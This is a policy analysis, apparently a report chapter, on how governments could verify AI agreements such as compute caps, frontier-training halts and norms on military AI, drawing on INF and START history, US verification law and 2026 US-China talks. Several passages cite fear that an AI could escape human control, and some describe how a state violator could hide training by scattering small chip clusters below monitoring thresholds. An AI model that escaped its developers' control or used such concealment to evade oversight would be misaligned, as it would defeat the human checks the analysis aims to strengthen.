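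Daley argues that if a government detects a prohibited training run after the violator has finished and copied the model, it has received "information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance. By this reasoning, a government would have to respond before the training run ends, whereas under the INF Treaty the United States would have had until a hidden force became usable.

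Seizing the violator's chips would still help, because serving a large model to many users takes a lot of hardware. But the violator could get some benefits from the model before the chips were seized. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. If a hidden model did the same for a hostile government, that government would still know the vulnerabilities after losing the chips.

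The injured country could also cancel the advantage by training an equal model itself. In one respect this would be easier than responding to a violation of the INF Treaty, which required the United States to destroy its missiles. The MIRI draft leaves chips in place so that people can keep using existing models, and a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform the violator's 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. Preparing the data and software would take longer, especially if the engineers were years out of practice.

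Matching the violator makes sense if the fear is that one country will gain power over another, but not if the fear is that an AI will escape human control, because a second dangerous model would only add to the danger. Scher and colleagues have the second fear, so they think a response must stop the training. They discuss destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might give a decade or more of warning, but they prefer to keep and monitor the chips because existing AI services are valuable. Under that approach, a violator with declared chips would need only hours or days to reach the cap.

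### Does small cheating stay harmless?

Harold Brown's double bind assumed that any cheating small enough to hide would be too small to matter. A thousand of the most advanced AI chips look harmless as a share of the total. Harack and colleagues put that total at a few million in 2025, so a thousand would have been less than 0.1 per cent of it.

But a single large training run can matter more than a country's share of the world's chips. In one year, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, 13 times the MIRI cap. If everyone else obeyed the cap, those chips could train a new model with more computation than any other new model. Under a cap of 10²⁷, they would reach only about 1 per cent of the limit in the same year. Hidden chips therefore matter more when the cap is low. Wiesner similarly thought hidden weapons would matter more when arsenals were small, whereas the treaty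 Brown defended had very high limits.

Small violations can also add up. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring, would together contain about 1,000 chips and cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices. The MIRI draft forbids owners to link them for a prohibited run, but the hardware in each building would be legal. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites without losing much efficiency. Detecting patterns of marginal violations, which James Baker added to Nitze's test, would therefore be more important here than it was for missiles.

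The risk of getting caught may still deter cheating. Unregistered chips would have no monitoring devices attached, so verifiers looking for a secret project that used them would rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing the project, at least one would succeed about 66 per cent of the time. The chances may well not be independent, since a project that chose its staff carefully would be harder to expose by any of these methods. But some of the staff might share the fears that led to the agreement, which would give them a reason to talk that Soviet missile crews did not have.

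A two-in-three chance of exposure might well deter a government that wanted a modest military advantage and expected a real penalty, but it would not satisfy anyone who believed that one successful violation could cause extinction. Brown's argument holds for AI only if the cap is far below the level at which models become dangerous and governments keep lowering it as algorithms improve. Each reduction makes small hidden clusters more useful to a violator.

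### Three kinds of agreement

Governments could agree on a norm for military use, a cap on training compute or a complete halt to frontier training, meaning the training of new models as capable as the best existing ones. The table compares the verification standards each could meet.

| Agreement | SALT-era "adequate" test | Nitze's "effective" test | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm on military use | Only if violations would matter little | No | Neither side gains much by cheating |
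| Compute cap | Yes, after years of preparation | Yes, if a response can stop a run or match its result | Nearly all chips are on a register, and the cap stays well below the danger |
| Halt on frontier training | Yes for large clusters, after similar preparation | Only if governments can stop a run before it ends | Research stops too, and both sides fear the result more than they want it |

A norm might require a human to make every decision to fire a weapon. Mittelsteadt suggests letting inspectors examine only the part of a drone that controls firing, which he calls a "verification zone", and keeping the rest secret. Inspectors would trace where the firing commands came from. If the commands could come from the secret part, inspectors would have to assume that AI might be giving them. He also proposes recording a digital fingerprint of the approved software so inspectors could later detect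 changes.

This could work for a drone in a hangar during an inspection. Afterwards, though, an air force could probably load different software onto thousands of drones within days of deciding to, and perhaps in the first hours of a war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they distinguished the SS-20 from the SS-25 by measuring the neutrons that the warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI system will do. Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

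Governments could call such a norm adequately verifiable only by predicting that violations would not matter much, as American officials did when they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention. That prediction would be risky for weapons that react faster than people can. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control and discuss confidence-building measures, which make military plans more open without setting limits. Governments could adopt such measures without claiming to have met either standard.

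A compute cap has the best chance of meeting Nitze's definition, but the register would have to cover almost every chip. Harack and colleagues ask how much a government should worry if a perfect monitoring system covers 80 per cent of the other side's hardware, and say that this depends on the agreement's political purpose. If the other side had a million H100s, the 200,000 outside the system could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three and a half hours. At 99.9 per cent coverage, 1,000 chips would still be unaccounted for, and they could reach the same total in 29 days.

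A higher cap would be easier to verify, because breaking it would take a larger cluster or more time. It would also permit more powerful models, so it would suit governments that think the danger is not imminent. Governments that think the danger is close would want a low cap, and would have to verify that much smaller clusters were not breaking it.

Like the INF Treaty, a halt would have the advantage of being a total ban, so evidence of a single frontier run would prove a violation. A halt would also make declared data centres simpler to monitor. Scher and colleagues explain that, with 2025 algorithms, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running one does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables between the chips, which would let operators run existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors were still unsure, they could have the chips switched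 off.

But the ban would have to cover more than training. Daley notes that some models gain new abilities when they have more time to reason about a question, with no further training. Scher and colleagues focused their draft on preventing the training of new models because they thought existing ones were not obviously capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that if developers built models that could do substantial AI research, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a halt agreed now might already need those controls.

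A halt also depends heavily on what the parties believe. If Washington and Beijing both thought the next generation of models might kill everyone, they would have as little reason to cheat as Rumsfeld saw under the Moscow Treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. A government that signed under pressure and privately thought the danger was exaggerated would have a strong motive to cheat, because it could take the lead while its rivals observed the halt.

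## Who decides whether the standard is met

In 1969 Nixon told Gerard Smith that he would judge for himself whether the United States could verify an agreement. Congress has since given others a say. When a president wants a treaty, intelligence agencies estimate what they can monitor, and military leaders advise on how much an undetected violation would matter. The State Department then writes a formal assessment, and the president submits the treaty to the Senate. Senators can consent, consent with reservations or refuse.

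The law doesn't require senators to apply either standard. As DeSutter pointed out during the New START debate, the Senate may consent to an unverifiable treaty. It may also reject one that every agency considers verifiable. Officials therefore use the terms "adequate" and "effective" to persuade senators, who may also have other reasons to vote for a treaty.

### From estimate to vote

DeSutter described how these assessments are made in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), shortly after seven years as the State Department's head of verification. The assistant secretary for verification prepares the administration's assessment, and the secretary of state signs it. The Senate will probably have asked the intelligence agencies for a separate assessment of how well they can monitor the treaty.

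In one document, intelligence analysts estimate the chance of detecting a violation, and in the other, the State Department judges whether that chance is good enough. Officials could therefore call START effectively verifiable without contradicting the analysts' doubts about stored missiles. They only had to argue that the gap in detection was tolerable.

Military advice is less formal, and generals can disagree. According to press reports in the CIA file on the INF Treaty, Bernard Rogers, a former NATO commander, said the treaty gave him "gas pains". John Galvin, his successor, told senators that he could still carry out his mission under it. Galvin was still serving, so he had a reason to support his president's treaty. Rogers had retired and could speak more freely, but he probably saw less current intelligence.

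Agencies also bargain over the monitoring tools before anyone assesses them. DeSutter recalls a dispute in the George W. Bush administration about how much missile-test data to exchange with Russia after START expired. She wanted to keep START's rules in full, with an exception for missile-defence tests. The Pentagon wanted none of the rules, while the intelligence agencies opposed her exception because they feared losing data. After months of argument, the administration adopted her position. The Obama administration later settled for much less data, apparently with the intelligence agencies' agreement, which DeSutter found disturbing. An agency may therefore have to assess a treaty that its own concessions helped weaken.

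### The law behind the assessment

The legal duty to report on verification dates from August 1977, when Congress added section 37 to the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. People often call it the Derwinski amendment, after Edward Derwinski, the Illinois congressman who proposed it. The amendment required the director of the arms control agency to tell Congress how far the United States could verify an agreement. When the agency became part of the State Department in 1999, the duty passed to the secretary of state. The provision is now section 306 of the act, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*).

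In November 1999, Congress amended the law's language about ensuring that agreements could be "adequately verified", removing "adequately" without substituting "effectively". The secretary must now report "the degree to which the components of such agreement can be verified". A secretary could comply by reporting that one provision was easy to verify and another almost impossible, leaving senators to decide whether the combination was acceptable.

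The same section requires the secretary to assume that the other party could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder. If an AI agreement left groups of up to 16 chips unmonitored and did not prohibit scattering chips to stay under that threshold, the secretary would have to assume that the other party might scatter them. Negotiators therefore have a reason to write detailed bans on concealment, although a government willing to break the agreement's main limit might ignore those bans too.

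Section 306 also requires the secretary to tell Congress how many people in each agency work full-time on verification, and to report any significant loss of verification ability after an agreement enters into force. The means of verification weakened, for example, when Russia stopped New START inspections.

A second law requires a report on compliance by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*. The secretary of state writes the report and must obtain the intelligence director's agreement, but need only consult the secretaries of defence and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. DeSutter explains that officials set out the treaty obligation, describe the suspicious activity and compare the two. If the evidence or the obligation is unclear, they use a label such as "likely violation". In 2009 she believed that no other country made formal assessments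 of this kind, and doubted that the United States would make them if Congress had not insisted.

Serious cases have a faster procedure. If the secretary of defence has good reason to suspect a threatening treaty violation that the latest annual report does not cover, he must notify the president. The president refers the case to the State Department for a review by several agencies, and Congress must receive the result within 60 days, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Sixty days is short compared with the five years it takes to build a radar, but a thousand hidden chips could break the MIRI draft's cap in about a month. The violator might therefore have a trained model a month before Congress received the result.

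The penalties in the same part of the code are also mild. After the annual report, the Treasury must identify people and companies that contributed to a violation, and federal agencies must stop giving them contracts unless the president grants a waiver. The president can delay this by up to 240 days while consulting the other government. These penalties would have little effect on a Chinese AI laboratory that has no American government contracts.

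### Which office does the work now

Another part of the 1999 law created the post DeSutter held. It requires the secretary to designate an assistant secretary to supervise verification and compliance, prepare the section 306 reports and represent policy officials in dealings with the intelligence agencies. The law also entitles this official to take part in the government's working groups on verification. But the president can exclude the assistant secretary on national security grounds, and so can the heads of certain agencies when a meeting concerns exceptionally sensitive information. The U.S. Code requires them to notify Congress in writing when they do.

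In DeSutter's time, the assistant secretary ran a bureau devoted to verification, compliance and implementation. By April 2025, the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability did this work, relying on the intelligence agencies for its factual evidence (State Department, 2025). Three months later, the department merged that bureau with the one responsible for nonproliferation to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees it, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the two earlier bureaus had often been at odds. The merged bureau presumably inherited the verification assessments, but it also handles export controls, visa screening and civil nuclear deals.

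An AI agreement would probably involve a second bureau, the new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which DiNanno testified leads the department's work on threats from AI. It has some experience of inspections, having recently inspected a Chinese research station under the Antarctic Treaty. It would know more about AI than the first bureau but less about treaties, and the secretary would have to decide which of them wrote the assessment.

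DiNanno's own test is that agreements must be "verifiable and enforceable". "Enforceable" is a useful addition because the United States did little about many of the violations it detected. But DiNanno did not say how well the United States must be able to verify an agreement, and no court can enforce an agreement between two rival nuclear powers.

The department may also have fewer people who can do the work. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the United States has lost "not simply an agency" but trained staff, working routines and professional relationships. The association campaigns for arms control, so it has an interest in such offices. The staffing figures that section 306 requires would be a good check on its claim.

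### The missing report of 1988

The INF hearings opened on 25 January 1988 without the verification report that the Derwinski amendment required. Senator Jesse Helms raised the matter when General William Burns came before the Senate for confirmation as head of the arms control agency. Burns agreed that the law required a report and said that work on it had begun and that he would speed it up.

Helms then wrote to Claiborne Pell, the chairman, suggesting that the committee postpone its remaining hearings until it received an adequate report. He based his suggestion on the law, but he also opposed the treaty and would have welcomed a delay. The hearings continued, with Galvin and five former defence secretaries among the witnesses that week.

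Because of the omission, the committee began questioning witnesses without the one document that Congress had demanded for the purpose. The omission may have been an attempt to avoid awkward findings, since a report that had to assume Soviet concealment would have dwelt on hidden missiles, the treaty's weakest point. Haste is an equally good explanation. Peter Samuel of the New York City Tribune reported that officials had made no systematic staff studies of the treaty's verification problems. John Adam wrote in the Washington Post that, according to participants, officials had rushed some analyses, including the one on whether to allow inspections of suspect sites. In November 1987 the House Intelligence Committee had unanimously complained that nobody was directing research on monitoring.

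Senators had other information, but much of it was secret. During the hearings, Helms had an aide hand Secretary of State George Shultz a document based on highly classified intelligence. Helms said it revealed a major Soviet violation. CIA director William Webster confirmed in a letter that the information came from a draft intelligence estimate and was substantially accurate. Shultz wondered aloud how Helms had obtained it and said the matter should be discussed with intelligence officials. The public could not check the claim and had to choose whether to believe a senator who opposed the treaty or a secretary of state who had negotiated it.

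Senators also had to wonder whether officials had pressured the analysts, as they reportedly had pressured the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over the SS-20 figures. If such pressure succeeds, senators may take agreement among the agencies as a sign that the evidence is strong.

Some senators bargained over the means of verification instead of the numbers. Robert Dole, the Republican leader, supported the treaty but said the intelligence agencies would need more resources to monitor it. A senator in his position can vote for a treaty that the United States cannot yet monitor well enough, on the understanding that Congress will pay for better satellites, but the treaty would then meet the standard only if Congress kept up the funding.

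Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin who later became defence secretary, proposed giving Congress a standing role in verification. This would provide continuity, since senators study a treaty closely for a few months before they vote, whereas disputes over compliance can last for years. Members who followed the evidence throughout would be harder to mislead and might recognise an old accusation when someone repeated it. But they might also leak intelligence, or use a minor discrepancy to attack a president of the other party.

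In 1999 Congress added a provision to section 306 that lets the chairman or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee demand an assessment of a proposal during negotiations. This gives the opposition party a right to information before the president signs an agreement, but it does not let Congress decide whether another country has complied.

### Treaty or executive agreement

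A president who expects to lose a treaty vote can choose another form of agreement, which changes how many people he must persuade.

| Form | Approval it needs | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
| Agreement that Congress approves by law | A majority in each house | A majority of the House, or usually 41 senators |
| Political commitment | The president's decision | Nobody beforehand |

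The second route is only a little easier in the Senate, because ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes. It also requires a House vote, which treaties do not. The third route avoids a vote in either house. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* notes that nonbinding commitments may require no Senate action, although Congress can still oversee them and controls the money for monitoring. Senators can also question the responsible officials at their confirmation hearings.

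The Arms Control and Disarmament Act restricts this choice. A president may not commit the country to limiting its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authority from Congress. A cap on training commercial AI models might not count as a limit on armaments, so government lawyers could argue that the president may accept it alone. That argument would be awkward to make if other officials were saying that a Chinese violation of the same cap would be militarily significant.

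Section 306 applies to arms control agreements in general, not just treaties, so avoiding the Senate would not by itself remove the duty to report on verification. An administration could still argue that an AI deal was a technology agreement and that section 306 did not cover it. Congress could settle the question in advance by amending section 306 to include AI agreements.

President Obama made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment and did not submit it as a treaty, but Congress passed a law that gave it time to review the deal and required a verification assessment. Opponents would have needed two thirds of both houses to override a veto, so 34 senators were enough to protect the deal, the same number that can defeat a treaty. International inspectors received extensive access in Iran, but President Trump left the deal in 2018 without asking Congress. A president can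 also leave a treaty, as Trump did with the INF Treaty a year later.

### What sixty years of agreements suggest

Governments could judge for themselves whether an AI agreement's standard is met, as Washington and Moscow did with theirs, or give the job to an international body. Researchers at a two-day event in April 2026 looked for guidance on this choice in a database of past agreements kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. About 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students took part, and the university published two studies from the event later that year.

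*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. It sorts the inspectors by employer: the parties, a new organisation that the treaty created, or an existing organisation. In treaties between two countries, the parties did the inspecting in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties among many countries used an organisation's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties.

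The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of arranging hundreds of mutual inspections, and add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. The database supports the first explanation better than the second, because it records what governments chose, not whether anyone believed the results. The sample is also small. Five per cent of even the whole database would be about five mechanisms, and several mechanisms may come from the same treaty.

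Organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses protecting satellites and other national technical means came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A treaty among many countries that also protected national technical means would therefore be new. It would be easier to defend in Washington, because section 306 requires the secretary to assume that the other parties might use any concealment the treaty permits.

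Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, asked whether governments verify agreements on dangerous weapons more strictly. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how much access inspectors have;
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover;
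- how independent the inspectors are;
- what the agreement provides for national technical means.

The first two features carry the most weight, followed by the next two. An online tool lets readers adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

| Agreement | Score | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| START | 58.7 | The two parties |
| New START | 56.8 | The two parties |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 | The two parties |
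| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 | International inspectors |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 36.5 | The parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 | No inspectors |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 | The parties |
| Seabed Treaty, on nuclear weapons under the sea | 13.8 | The parties |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the others, but the treaty on biological weapons, which are extremely dangerous, scored only 18.8. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They credit the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides could demand strict checks and had equal reason to. This explanation fits the American-Soviet treaties well but fits the Iran deal badly, because the nuclear limits and inspections applied only to Iran, which accepted them in return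 for sanctions relief.

The scores measure what an agreement provides, which may differ from what inspectors do. New START ranks second although neither side inspected the other in the treaty's last three years. A high score also does not mean that verification is adequate or effective. START scores higher than the INF Treaty, but START needed more monitoring because it limited missiles instead of banning them. Someone using the scores to design an AI agreement would still have to determine how large a violation the system could miss.

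Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, but Wan and colleagues find that treaties among many countries produce weaker verification, even when the weapons are equally dangerous. Both could be right. A treaty with a hundred members may need an inspectorate because its members cannot all inspect one another. But a hundred governments would have to agree on the inspectorate's powers, so they may give it little access.

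### Options for an AI agreement

The simplest arrangement would leave the judgement to each party. The United States would use its own intelligence and whatever inspections China allowed, and China would do the same. Neither would have to reveal its sources to other countries or accept a foreign official's opinion about its security. But if they disagreed, nobody could settle the matter, as happened with Russia's 9M729 missile. Countries without good intelligence agencies would have to rely on the American or Chinese judgement.

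An international inspectorate could give those countries evidence of their own. It might also make a response easier to organise, since Iklé warned that the public would want authoritative and impartial evidence of a violation. However, governments would worry about what inspectors from many countries might learn in data centres that do military work. The inspectorate's members would also have to agree on how to interpret the findings.

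Inspectors may also need permission to begin. Formal challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another and demands a visit, tend to go unused when a great power backs the suspect, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They propose a hybrid system with three parts. A monitoring network would track power use, chip exports, patterns in cloud computing and data that firms supplied voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when something looked odd or a member asked. Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make the accusation.

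Automatic triggers for inspections would protect a small country from retaliation for accusing a large one. But governments would have to agree on how unusual a reading must be to trigger an inspection. A low threshold would lead to inspections of many compliant data centres, while a high one would let a careful violator stay just below it. Governments would argue about the threshold during the negotiations instead of about each suspicious case. That is probably better, because they would not yet know whom the threshold would catch.

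Another hybrid would build on the old distinction between monitoring and verification. Krass observed that people agree more easily on what the evidence is than on what it means. An inspectorate could count chips, measure computing and publish the results, and each government could then decide whether a discrepancy threatened its security. The United States would have to make its own judgement in any case, because section 306 gives that duty to the secretary of state. Some disputes would remain, but governments would be arguing about the same figures.

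Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept less than this. They think reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events could carry over to AI, but that deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to obtain or justify. If they are right, governments should be careful not to overstate what the resulting agreement can verify. DeSutter used the phrase "feel-good verification" for inspections that have almost no chance of finding a violation but persuade people that the problem is solved. A register that relied on honest reporting would be useful for many purposes, but it would not expose a laboratory that decided to hide.

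### Evidence in private hands

Private companies took part in earlier arms control too. Soviet inspectors spent years outside a privately owned rocket factory in Utah. But the American government bought the factory's missiles and could make cooperation a condition of the work. AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public, and they hold the training records, the power data and the models. The government could not confidently declare the country's large training runs to China unless the companies told it about them.

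Verification at present depends heavily on the goodwill of AI companies. In autumn 2026, Trump announced that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A voluntary promise would be a weak basis for assuring a rival. Congress would probably have to pass a law giving inspectors access to private data centres, so a president who avoided a congressional vote on the agreement might still need one to carry it out.

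The companies also employ most of the people who understand the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons body already loses experienced people because it makes staff leave after seven years. Governments could borrow engineers from the companies, but those engineers might be inspecting a competitor or a future employer.

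Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are another source of expertise. They test what models can do. Intelligence agencies have traditionally had little reason to learn this, but they are better at finding hidden buildings. A useful assessment would need both kinds of expertise and frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, whereas the inspection rules for chemical weapons have stayed largely the same since 1997.

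It is also unclear who would decide which capabilities are significant. For missiles, the Joint Chiefs were the obvious people to ask, even when they declined to give a number. They could also judge an AI system that controlled weapons, but they have less claim to judge a model that might help someone make a virus, and perhaps none to judge whether a model could escape its developers' control. The compliance law lists the defence and energy departments and the Joint Chiefs among those to be consulted, but it does not list an AI institute.

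Developers know the most about their models, but they have money at stake. A company might call a capability harmless if a limit would stop it from selling a model, but call the same capability dangerous if a Chinese rival had it. In 1992 the Senate Intelligence Committee wanted the military to define dangerous cheating before the intelligence agencies described what they could detect. The same order would make sense for an AI agreement. A panel could set the threshold before anyone knew which company or country had crossed it, and revise it on a fixed schedule.

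### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

On 4 October 2026 Trump created a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal policy on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its joint head. Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), the vice president and the treasury secretary. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

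Its work so far is mostly domestic. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reported two weeks later that it was focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. It could still be useful in negotiations because it brings together officials who know about intelligence, military technology and the companies.

Clayton's two jobs could conflict, however. As intelligence director, he must agree to the annual compliance report, and his agencies would estimate how well the United States could monitor an AI agreement. As head of the task force, he is supposed to keep America ahead in AI. If Trump wanted an agreement, Clayton's analysts might feel pressure to be optimistic about monitoring, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly did in 1988. If Trump wanted to avoid an agreement, they might feel pressure to say nobody could verify one.

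In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes it as a channel for AI safety. The channel could let officials agree on what to measure before they try to agree on limits.

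In November, Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They still agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

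The Shenzhen understanding is a norm on military use, the kind of AI agreement that is hardest to verify. It appears to be a political commitment, so the Senate does not have to vote on it. The two governments have announced no inspections for the State Department to assess. Each leader can decide for himself whether the other is keeping his word, which is roughly the authority Nixon claimed in 1969.
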